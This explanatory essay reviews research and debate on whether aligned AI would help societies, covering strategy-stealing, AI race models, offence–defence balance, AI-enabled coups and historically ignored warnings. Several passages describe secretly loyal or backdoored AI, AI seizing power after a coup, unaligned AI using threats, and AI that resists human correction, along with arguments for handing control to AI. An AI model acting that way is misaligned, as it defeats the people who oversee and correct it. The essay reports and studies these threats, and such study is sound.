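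Davidson doubts that everyone could lose power if alignment is solved. Only a few states and companies lead in AI, so perhaps dozens of people control them. Truthful, superintelligent assistants could warn these leaders that their actions were leading to catastrophe, and the leaders would have strong selfish reasons to cooperate. He guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite solved alignment are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

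Kulveit replied that formal control can outlast real control. British officials still collect taxes in the name of a king who now has little say in how the government spends them. Another commenter objected that English kings resisted losing their powers, as when Charles I fought Parliament and was executed. That suggests that leaders notice when they are losing power and fight to keep it, which supports Davidson but is much less reassuring for everyone else.

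Davidson also looked for the strongest case against his own view. In his scenario, developers know how to make truthful AI, but customers prefer models that flatter them and their political side. A company stops selling truthful models because they make it look bad. It doesn't want to admit this even internally, so its own staff lose access to them too. Governments likewise choose AI that justifies whatever they are doing to compete. A minority still has honest advisers, but everyone else hears their warnings as attacks. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. Employees would also have good reasons to want honest models for themselves.

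### Help that needs less skill

Following advice usually takes less skill than producing it. A patient can take an antibiotic without knowing any pharmacology. But the patient is relying on drug trials, trained doctors and a regulator that can ban bad drugs, all of which took generations to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could earn trust faster by building up a record of forecasts and mathematical answers that people can verify. People might then trust it on questions where they can't check the answers. It would still be a stretch to trust its advice about an arms treaty because it forecast inflation well. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect that some people will become more stubborn once they know that AI can argue well for any view.

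AI can also do the work itself, which leaves fewer people to persuade. If an AI system can find and repair the flaws in a hospital's software, the hospital needs only one manager willing to approve the repairs, and that manager doesn't have to understand them. Davidson goes much further, writing that humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that it could be a grave mistake *not* to hand control to aligned AI that would do better.

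For governments, that raises the question of whom the AI should be aligned to. Kulveit pointed out that if a government's AI systems serve the state in general, human officials may end up merely approving the systems' decisions, and if the systems serve the president personally, a republic has become a dictatorship. There are options in between, such as systems that answer to ministers but report to courts and legislatures. Delegation reduces the skill needed for small, well-defined jobs, but delegating government would take a great deal of skill, because someone would have to design such an arrangement and get rival politicians to accept it. This is the kind of governance problem that people hoped to leave to AI.

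Competition could also force the choice. One commenter imagined two rival teams of humans and AI systems. The first tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The second adds the condition that its humans must stay in charge. The commenter expected the first team to survive, with its humans no longer in power. Greenblatt replied that an aligned AI could pursue power for the second team just as effectively and leave the humans to decide what to do with the results, so the condition would put the team at very little disadvantage. He is probably right if the humans only need to set the final goals, but if they insist on approving each decision, they will be slower than a rival that doesn't.

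### A threshold model

Small benefits from AI can also lead to larger ones. A ministry that saves time by using AI to summarise documents can use that time to learn to apply AI to harder tasks. Whether this is enough depends on how fast the ministry's problems are growing. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare very rapid technological progress to living through the last century while awake for an hour and forty minutes a day.

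A simple model captures both effects. All the numbers are invented, including the scale on which competence is measured. Each year, AI adds a fifth of a society's existing competence, since more competent societies make better use of it, and the pressure of new problems takes some away:

**next year's competence = 1.2 × this year's competence − pressure**

If the pressure is 10 points a year, the threshold is 50, because a fifth of 50 is 10. A society above 50 improves, and one below it declines.

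| Case | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 60 | 62.0 | 64.4 | 67.3 | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| Below the threshold | 40 | 38.0 | 35.6 | 32.7 | 29.3 | 25.1 |
| Starts at 60, but pressure grows 10% a year | 60 | 62.0 | 63.4 | 64.0 | 63.5 | 61.5 |
| Starts at 40, with 4 extra points of help a year | 40 | 42.0 | 44.4 | 47.3 | 50.7 | 54.9 |

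The society with growing pressure improves for three years and then declines, so anyone who judged AI's effect on it in the second year would have been too optimistic. To keep improving indefinitely, it would have needed to start above 100 instead of 50. In general, the starting level has to exceed the first year's pressure divided by the difference between the two growth rates, here 10 ÷ (0.20 − 0.10). If pressure grows at least as fast as AI multiplies competence, no starting level is high enough.

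In the last case, AI also provides 4 points of help a year that take no competence to use, such as automatic software repairs. This lowers the threshold from 50 to 30, so a society that would have declined improves instead. Modest, mundane tools that work for everybody could therefore matter more than excellent advice that only well-run governments can use.

The model may be wrong about who benefits. AI might help weak institutions most, because they have the most room to improve and the fewest experts of their own. In that case the gap would narrow, and there might be no threshold. Experiments on people making decisions with AI advice can test part of this, although a country is harder to improve than a person. The model also wrongly treats competence as a single ability.

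### When the circle is vicious

An institution needs only enough competence to take the first useful step, if that step is easy and its benefits make the next one easier. For example, a poorly run water company might still be able to approve an AI system's repair of its software. If it then spent the savings on an engineer who could judge more ambitious proposals, it would be better able to use the next system.

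People can't use AI advice on their own to fix a shortcoming that keeps them from accepting the advice. A president who punishes anyone who brings bad news would benefit from an adviser who told him so, but he would get rid of that adviser. Similarly, a better AI arms inspector won't help two governments that suspect each other's software, because each would distrust an inspector the other had built. Outsiders can sometimes solve these problems. Voters can replace the president, and a country that both governments trust might build and test the inspector.

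Such outsiders need to be in place and have some power before they are needed. A legislature could require ministers to show an independent auditor the AI advice they received on major decisions, including the advice they rejected. This would make it harder for ministers to keep asking a model until it gave the answer they wanted, though it wouldn't make them wise. The rule would be easiest to pass while ministers still depend on the legislature's support.

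## Models of races, attack and defence, and unequal access

A legislature that inspects a minister's AI advice will probably have AI advisers of its own, as will the minister's party, foreign governments and criminal gangs. If every side has an aligned assistant, their efforts may cancel out or leave everyone worse off. Researchers have built simple models of such contests. The models contain no data, but they help show what a hopeful or gloomy forecast has to assume.

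### Keeping a share of influence

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano considered a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control 99%. If the humans are split into 99 equal groups, each group has as many resources as the AI. If each group is also as good as the AI at gaining influence, then by symmetry it should end up with as much influence as the AI, and humans as a whole should keep about 99% of the total.

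This works only if people can copy whatever the AI does. Christiano's assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that gives it a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence that the group can decide how to use later. For example, if the AI gets rich by building power stations, people with aligned assistants can do the same.

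The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible.

Christiano offered the assumption as a premise for other arguments and listed many ways it could fail. The most obvious is that people may not solve alignment, which would leave the unaligned AI with the advantage of better thinking. An unaligned AI might also threaten to kill people, and a group that needs people to stay alive could not easily make the same threat. People also spend much of their resources on the present, while an AI that cares only about the distant future can save everything. Christiano thought this would give the AI a one-time advantage, not a growing one. In the comments he added that some people might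 hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

Wei Dai saw a deeper problem. Human users make many mistakes that an ideal strategist would not, such as failing to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it, and an assistant that respects those mistakes will do worse than an AI that simply pursues its goal. Christiano replied that he imagined users saying something more like "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it" than "start a car company", and leaving the strategy to the AI. Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected that Christiano was relying on narrow wishes to argue that the AI would be safe and on broad ones to argue that it could compete. Christiano answered that he meant what users would prefer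 on reflection, but Dai's worry still seems right for users who insist on approving each step.

If everyone has aligned AI of similar quality, the same reasoning suggests that everyone roughly keeps their share of influence. That is reassuring for a small democracy, but it also means that a dictator would keep his share. The argument also treats influence as a fixed total divided among the groups, so it doesn't account for conflicts that shrink the total, such as a nuclear war after which two states might each keep half of what is left.

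### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a contest that can end in disaster for everyone. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest score:

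**score = capability − safety**

The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 2, the gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice the most a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

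Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. They did this for three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows every team's.

If two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2 know nothing, both choose complete safety. A team that cut its safety level to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 55%, but a tenth of those wins would end in disaster, so its chance of success would fall to 49%.

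If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability. A weak team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25, because it has little hope of winning otherwise. The overall risk of disaster is one in three.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can set its safety level no higher than its lead without risking defeat. Suppose the two capabilities are 1.5 and 1.1. With a safety level of 0.4, the leader scores 1.1, which the other team can't beat even if it takes no precautions. With a safety level of 0.6, the leader would score only 0.9, and the other team could win by cutting its own safety below 0.2. So the leader chooses 0.4 and accepts a 60% chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the risk is five in twelve, or about 42%.

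Putting other values into the formulas gives these risks of disaster:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Less enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Skill matters less (µ = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Both changes (e = 0.5, µ = 1) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

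The direction of each change matters, not the percentages, which are not forecasts because real teams can change course partway through and are not all equally hostile to each other.

Better strategic advice would not improve any number in the table, because in equilibrium each team is already making its best choice given what the other does. To lower the risk, assistants would have to change the conditions the teams face.

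If AI systems did much of the safety testing, precautions might slow a team down only half as much. In the model, that has the same effect as doubling µ. Going from µ = 1 to µ = 2 cuts the risk from 67% to 33% when each team knows only its own capability. But if anyone can rent AI systems to do research, the teams might also become more equal in skill, which lowers µ and raises the risk.

AI assistants could also raise or lower enmity (e). They might help rivals agree to share the benefits, so that losing the race would matter less. But if the winner's AI obeys only the winner, the loser may end up under the winner's rule, and e is likely to be high. Armstrong and colleagues left out values of e above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, though some governments may have that preference.

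Cheap AI labour would probably let more teams enter the race, which usually makes it more dangerous. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Assistants that are good at analysing intelligence would tell each side more about the other. In the model, this raises the risk for bitter rivals, though it can lower it when enmity is low and skill matters little, as in the fourth row. The teams in the model can't make agreements, so this result isn't a good argument against arms inspectors. Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. An agreement that both sides could verify might let them choose more safety than either would choose alone.

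### Attack first, defence later

Unlike a race, a contest between attackers and defenders doesn't end when one side finishes first. The offence–defence balance is how much an attacker must invest to defeat a given amount of defensive effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argued that the side AI favours can change as both sides invest more. In many contests, growth in investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

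One of their examples is the search for flaws in software. An attacker wants a "zero day", a flaw that the defender hasn't found. Suppose a system has 10 flaws, each unit of effort finds one of them, and the two sides search independently. Then

**expected zero days = flaws the attacker finds × share of flaws the defender has missed**

If each side puts in one unit of effort, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero days. The expected number peaks at 2.5 when each side puts in five units, then falls to 1.6 at eight. At ten units it is zero because the defender has found everything.

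Garfinkel and Dafoe gave four conditions that together produce this pattern: a defender can hold any point it fully covers, it can cover every point if it invests enough, it leaves gaps for the attacker to exploit if it invests less, and an attack that fails at every point fails altogether. Before the Second World War, France built a chain of forts called the Maginot Line but did not extend it along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany went round it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that doubling both sides' resources would have helped the defence.

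Missile defence seems to be an exception. A warship can't surround itself with a wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. If it fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, 4% of the missiles get through, which is 4 out of 100 or 40 out of 1,000. The attacker therefore gains whenever both sides expand their arsenals.

If AI makes it easier for everyone to search for flaws, it will move both sides along the curve, possibly through a dangerous period before defence catches up. But Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-term effect ambiguous. Both sides' automated tools might tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender, since a flaw that both sides know about is no longer a zero day. In the long run, defenders need to find flaws faster than programmers add them. They also need to repair those flaws, which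 happens instantly in the simple model.

Unequal access can matter more than the shape of the curve. If the attacker puts in eight units of effort and the defender two, the attacker can expect 6.4 zero days. If the defender puts in eight and the attacker two, the attacker can expect only 0.4. A tax office using last year's model could easily be the defender in the first case. Giving defenders a new model first, or using the months before open-weight models catch up, is an attempt to put them in the second case.

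Some people doubt that there will be a dangerous period. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, pointed out that the rate at which people die in conflicts shows no long-run trend, despite all the weapons people have invented. A reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, found this less reassuring, partly because deaths don't measure the balance between offence and defence. That seems right, since nuclear weapons made it much easier to destroy a city but may also have frightened governments out of fighting.

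A gradual shift in advantage from attack to defence could also make states worse off before it makes them better off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm. The states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one. With a moderate attack advantage, they need expensive arsenals to deter each other, and any wars are large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quicker and smaller.

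### Defences that people would refuse

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argued that good, powerful artificial general intelligence (AGI) might often fail to protect the world against bad AGI. Attack may be easier than defence, the defenders may lack resources, and people may not trust their own AI enough to let it act. He doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or more resilient societies would solve this. The measures that might work are extreme, and most people would probably reject them: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, setting up a massive defence system, or relying on friendly AI that doesn't let humans correct it.

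Intent alignment makes such refusals effective. An assistant might see that it could stop a rogue system by breaking into a foreign data centre, but it won't do so if its principal forbids it, and most principals would, because it is a crime. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* similarly argues that the people and companies that own defensive AI must obey the law and would be liable for what their systems did, whereas an out-of-control AI can ignore the law. According to *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, the people in charge of the first AGI may not dare to stop others from building their own, so AGI that can improve itself may spread until there is a disaster. Governments might be bolder, but that would increase the risk of nuclear war.

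Laws can change, though. A legislature could decide in advance what a defensive AI may do in an emergency, much as the law lets police break down a door if a judge has signed a warrant. People also accept stricter measures after a disaster, which helps if the first one is survivable.

Many useful defences are not extreme, and few people would object to repairing software or screening orders for dangerous genetic material. Whether these are enough depends on how much damage one successful attack can do. In the software example, defenders who make eight units of effort still leave the attacker 1.6 zero days. A bank could probably tolerate that, but if each gap were a chance to start a pandemic, the risk would be intolerable and Byrnes's pessimism would be much harder to answer.

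### Seizing power with obedient AI

The strategy-stealing argument assumes that groups have comparable AI, so it offers little reassurance if one group's AI is far better than everyone else's. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use such an advantage to take over a state, including an established democracy. It describes three dangers of AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

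The first is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. A head of state could push for military systems that put his commands above the law, and he would then no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse to fire. After a coup, he could use AI to replace even the allies who had helped him.

AI could also be *secretly* loyal. The chief executive of an AI company might order its systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to the one after that. Years later, an army might buy systems that pass all its tests but still serve the chief executive. Researchers have already built small demonstration models whose goals stay hidden until a trigger appears.

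The third danger is exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues estimated that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion AI workers at once, if AI used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000. A few executives or officials who kept these workers to themselves could use them to design weapons or take control of a military's robots. They might not need to control most of the armed forces, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

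Solving alignment doesn't remove these dangers and may even make a coup more tempting. Davidson and colleagues noted that people are less likely to attempt one with obviously misaligned AI.

Misaligned AI is still not a protection against tyranny, because a plotter who doesn't know about the misalignment may go ahead with a coup and then lose power to the AI. A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting such a coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. If so, measures that prevent coups would also make an AI takeover less likely.

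### Lawful refusal and shared access

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups. AI systems that do research should also refuse to insert secret loyalties or get around security. Such rules would restore something like the soldier's ability to refuse an unlawful order, and a machine that refuses can't be frightened or bribed into complying. But the AI would no longer simply do what its principal wants, since intent alignment would have to operate within limits that somebody else had set.

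AI that refuses illegal orders works best against a sudden, plainly illegal seizure of power. It is weaker against a leader who packs the courts, rewrites the election rules and stays within the law at each step. AI that always follows the current law would also obey laws written by a dictator. Whoever controls the training could also remove the refusals, so Davidson and colleagues want independent auditors to examine models and their training data. They also want security measures that even senior executives can't override.

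Their other main protection is to share access to the best AI. If legislators, courts, auditors and rival companies had systems as good as the president's, they could copy his strategies or spot a plot early. This would restore the conditions that the strategy-stealing argument depends on. Governments could also buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

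Sharing also gives more people the means to attack. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, makes hacking faster and less dependent on expertise. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* warns that as such abilities spread to other companies and then to open models, smaller groups will be able to cause serious political disruption. Giving a court or an opposition party supervised access seems much safer than publishing the model's parameters for anyone to download. But someone still has to choose who gets access, and incumbents might choose their friends. A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* imagined leaders using fear of a coup to justify putting their own allies in charge of AI laboratories, or racing even faster against China.

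Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader might remove many of these protections while preparing a coup. They think the protections are still worth having, because a leader may only consider seizing power when an easy opportunity appears, and because the leader has no authority to remove some safeguards, such as oversight by another branch of government. They also argue that even powerful people have good reason to support such rules while they don't know who would end up in control. A general, for example, is more likely to become unnecessary in such a coup than to lead it.

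## How leaders have treated warnings from experts and intelligence services

In the models of races and attacks, each side acts on what it knows, but real leaders have often had good information about a danger and done little with it. Their reasons bear on whether aligned AI would help. A better adviser might have changed the outcome when a warning was too vague, but would probably have failed too when the leader didn't want to believe it.

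### Stalin in 1941

On 16 June 1941, Soviet intelligence officers in Berlin sent Moscow an emergency message that Hitler had decided to attack the Soviet Union on 22 June. According to Espionage History Archive's *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015), a first-person account by a senior Soviet intelligence officer, the message went straight to the highest levels, and Stalin called a meeting for the next day. Greenspan, writing for History.com, repeats a claim that Soviet intelligence gave the exact or almost exact date at least 47 times in the ten days before the invasion.

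Stalin didn't believe warnings that Germany was about to invade the Soviet Union in 1941. In *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, the historian Kirill Anderson recounts that about a week before the invasion, Stalin wrote on one report that the agent who sent it was a "disinformer". Anderson adds that Stalin was receiving very contradictory reports and preferred those that predicted a later war, because he hoped for more time.

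Stalin was also sure that Hitler would finish his war with Britain first. German officials encouraged this belief with a deception campaign that Hitler partly directed. It may have included two personal letters telling Stalin that German troops were in the east to escape British bombing. In *What Stalin Knew*, a review of a book by the former CIA officer David Murphy, Steury (2006) explains that once Stalin suspected a plot to deceive him about Germany, he saw every ambiguous report as confirmation.

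Stalin's officials had learned that it was dangerous to disagree with him. Ivan Proskurov, who ran military intelligence until 1940, insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and the secret police shot him in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, altered or suppressed reports that Stalin wouldn't like, and prospered. Intent-aligned AI would not have solved this problem by itself, because an assistant that did what Golikov wanted would have helped him alter the reports.

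### Israel in 1973

Israeli leaders were much more willing than Stalin to hear bad news, but a fixed idea misled them too. Their intelligence officers held what became known as "the concept", which Brookings' *The fog of certainty* describes as the assumption that Arab states would not start a war they couldn't win. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), they expected Egypt to wait until it had aircraft that could destroy the Israeli Air Force and missiles that could deter Israel from striking deep into Egypt. This was reasonable, but Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, could gain from a limited war without winning it.

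The leaders also thought they would have time to prepare. Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* reports that Uri Bar-Joseph, who has studied the failure for years, blames their certainty that they would get at least 48 hours' warning. They were relying on secret taps on Arab communication lines. According to Bar-Joseph's account in The Forward's *In the Trenches, Panic and Disillusionment*, the defence minister and the chief of staff asked Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, whether he had switched the taps on. Zeira said he had, but he had left them off because he was confident there would be no war and didn't want to risk exposing them.

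On the night of 5 October, Ashraf Marwan, an adviser to Sadat who spied for Israel, told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day. They did, before Israel had called up most of its reserves. Zeira and the chief of staff lost their jobs because of an official commission's findings. Israelis still argue about whether the politicians deserved more of the blame. *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* (Oren, 2022) draws on memoirs and declassified documents to revise the commission's account.

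### The United States in 2001

In the summer of 2001, American officials responded to warnings about al-Qaeda with much more action abroad than at home. *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, describes months of alarms about "spectacular" attacks. The Navy moved its Fifth Fleet out of port in Bahrain, the State Department closed the embassy in Yemen, and operations involving 20 countries disrupted groups linked to al-Qaeda.

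Most of the reports concerned threats overseas. President Bush asked several times whether any threats involved the United States, and on 6 August CIA analysts answered with an article headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". They mentioned suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings but gave no date or attackers' names. They wrote that the FBI was running about 70 related investigations. Bush told the Commission that he had taken the article to be historical and found the investigations heartening. His national security staff held no meeting about the article.

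Information also failed to reach lower levels of government. At a meeting on 5 July, officials from domestic agencies understood that they could brief their superiors but not alert their field offices. An immigration official asked for a summary she could pass on and never got one. The date many had feared, 4 July, had passed quietly, and some people in the government wondered whether the threats were a trick to study American reactions.

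### Ukraine in 2022

In October 2021, President Biden's advisers told him that Russia was likely to attack Ukraine that winter. Avril Haines, his director of national intelligence, warned NATO, but only Britain and the Baltic states took the warning seriously, according to The Brussels Times' *US warned of Russian invasion for months but EU dithered*. The American and British governments then published much of their evidence. Their main purpose was to persuade allies, and deterring Russia was a lesser one, according to NDU Press (2023).

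Anybody could check the satellite photographs of Russian troops, so the disagreement was about what President Putin intended. French military intelligence thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Putin had other options. They were right about the cost but assumed he would weigh it as they did. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and needed help to get out.

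Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also doubted that Putin would attack, and he had another reason to play down the danger. Talk of war was frightening investors, and he feared that panic would drive people out of the country and make it easier to conquer. Even with a perfectly accurate forecast, he would have had to weigh the benefits of warning the public against these risks, though the forecast might have persuaded him to prepare faster in private.

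American and British intelligence services already had a damaged reputation when they warned that Russia might invade Ukraine. Harper's *Operation Overshare* (2022) describes their spies as having spent nearly two decades in disgrace over false claims about Iraqi weapons. Officials then suggested that Russia might invade on 20 January 2022 and later on 16 February, but it did not invade on either date. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* notes that critics mocked the later warnings by citing the boy who cried wolf. Russia invaded on 24 February.

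Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, partly overcame allies' doubts by offering a deal they could accept without agreeing on whether an invasion was coming. LRT's *'Only Brits and Balts were onboard'* (2022) quotes him recalling that he told allies the Americans would take diplomacy seriously if the allies took military planning seriously in return.

### Pandemic plans before 2020

Many governments neglected warnings from public health experts, even though these experts, unlike intelligence services, had no enemy trying to deceive them. In October 2016, British ministers and officials rehearsed a flu pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus. Its organisers concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. Officials later paused some of the follow-up work so that they could prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. In September 2019, months before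 COVID-19 appeared, an international panel of health experts and politicians called the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board told world leaders that a fast-moving respiratory virus could kill tens of millions of people.

The experts couldn't say when a pandemic would come or which virus would cause it, and the British had planned mainly for flu. Even with a better forecast, ministers would have had to weigh preparation against problems that had a deadline. A minister who buys protective equipment spends money this year, and a later government may get the benefit. South Korea was better prepared, largely because an outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, had killed 38 people there in 2015. Its officials had seen for themselves the effects of being unready, which British officials had only read about.

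### Warnings that people heeded

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established what caused the loss.

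The Montreal Protocol was easier for governments to sign because it initially required them only to cut the main ozone-depleting gases by half by the end of the century, and they could tighten it as the evidence improved. A few companies made most of these gases, and they could sell substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, giving them a reason to join. In 1990, governments agreed to phase out the gases completely.

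At Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines, officials acted on volcanologists' warnings within weeks. Steam explosions began in April 1991, and Filipino and American volcanologists set up instruments and a five-level alert scale. Many people doubted the danger because the volcano had been quiet for about 500 years, so the volcanologists showed officials a video of what eruptions could do. Tens of thousands of people left before the main eruption on 15 June, including about 15,000 who left an American air base on 10 June. Hundreds of people died, but the volcanologists estimated that the forecasts had saved at least 5,000 lives.

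A month before the Colombian volcano Nevado del Ruiz erupted in 1985, scientists had mapped the danger. Officials were reluctant to pay for an early evacuation that might prove unnecessary, and mudflows killed about 23,000 people.

Before 2000, many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might have treated 2000 as 1900. Programmers had pointed this out since the 1970s, but most organisations waited until the 1990s to act. They then spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and few serious failures followed. Some countries that had done much less also had little trouble, so it's hard to know how much of the work was necessary.

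Specific warnings are easier to act on, but whether the recipient can check the warning seems to matter more. An engineer could set a test computer's clock to 1 January 2000 and see what broke, and a mayor near Pinatubo could see the steam. Stalin had the exact date of the German invasion and still did nothing. He could see German troops, but he had no way to check whether Hitler meant to attack.

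The year-2000 repairs were expensive, so a low total cost can't be essential for leaders to act on a warning. It helped that a bank that repaired its software protected itself, whatever other banks did. The ozone treaty's negotiators had to create a similar incentive through trade rules. Trust also mattered, and it was easier to build when the threat was a volcano than when it was an enemy hiding its plans, as the German, Egyptian and Russian governments all did. AI could make such deception easier.

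### Explanations for ignored warnings

Scholars disagree about how much leaders are to blame for intelligence failures. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the American political scientist Richard Betts argued that the worst failures usually come from leaders' psychology, because leaders often dismiss correct estimates. He therefore thought it impossible to separate intelligence failure from policy failure. He also doubted the usual remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the accepted view. AI could do this job at almost no cost, but officials may learn to ignore a system that they know will object to everything.

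Erik Dahl thinks leaders need precise warnings they can act on, and need to be receptive to them. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, he rejects the popular idea that warnings fail because analysts lack imagination or lose the important signals among the noise. START's *Dr. Erik Dahl speaks about intelligence failure and his unique map improvement* adds that he questions the demand for more long-range, big-picture intelligence.

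The contrast between Pearl Harbor and Midway illustrates his argument. According to an Air University review of the book, American commanders were unreceptive to warnings of a carrier attack before Pearl Harbor but receptive before Midway six months later. The warnings before Midway were also easier to test. American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway, so they had the base there radio that it was short of fresh water. Soon afterwards they intercepted a Japanese message reporting that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz sent his carriers to wait for the attack.

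In *Warning about War*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) asked whether the ignored warnings had been as good as people later claimed. They compared how three governments and three international organisations responded to warnings about Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine between 1994 and 2014. They treat a warning as an attempt to persuade, and its success depends on the kind of conflict, the political situation and the relationship between the person warning and the person listening. Meyer said in King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) that their findings challenge accounts that mostly blame leaders for being unreceptive and lacking political will.

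In January 1994, Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations force in Rwanda, told headquarters that an informant had described hidden weapons and a plan to kill Tutsis. Dallaire wanted to seize the weapons, but his superiors refused because they feared a trap and another disaster like the one that had killed peacekeepers in Somalia the year before. The genocide began in April. An AI system could have made Dallaire's message more persuasive, but it would have had trouble showing from New York that the informant was honest.

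### Hindsight and missing cases

Once people know that an attack happened, they notice the reports that predicted it more than the others. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known nineteenth-century war and told different readers different outcomes. Readers tended to think the outcome they were told had been likely from the start. Steury makes a similar criticism of Murphy's book on Stalin. By one count, Stalin received 87 credible warnings, but Steury points out that some German troop movements in 1940 may have had nothing to do with an invasion.

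The famous cases are also a biased sample. War Room, the US Army War College's journal, notes in its introduction to an interview with Betts that successes such as thwarted attacks are far more numerous than failures but get less attention. A successful warning can even look like a mistake, because if a government mobilises and the enemy calls off the attack, critics will complain about the cost. So the well-known failures don't show that leaders usually ignore good advice.

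Leaders also act on bad warnings. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's analysts disagreed about the nuclear programme, and experts at the Department of Energy doubted that the aluminium tubes cited as central evidence were for enriching uranium. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and inspectors found no weapons stockpiles. The Bush administration already wanted to remove Saddam Hussein, so it was much more receptive to this warning than Stalin was to correct ones.

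### Why most warnings of rare events are wrong

Ignoring a warning can be reasonable because false alarms outnumber real ones when the event is rare. Suppose that officials watch 10,000 situations, such as military build-ups, and that 1% of them end in an attack. Their analysts detect 80% of the attacks and raise a false alarm in 5% of the other cases. They will correctly warn of 80 of the 100 attacks, but they will also raise 495 false alarms, so only 80 of their 575 warnings, or about 14%, will be right. In general,

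**share of warnings that are right = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)**

where p is the chance of the event, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

| Chance of the event | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 80% | 0.5% | 62% |
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 64% |

Cutting false alarms by 90% makes warnings much more credible, while detecting every attack barely improves their credibility. AI could reduce false alarms by checking each alarm against more evidence. It could also increase them if every office buys a system that raises alarms and nobody wants to be responsible for switching it off.

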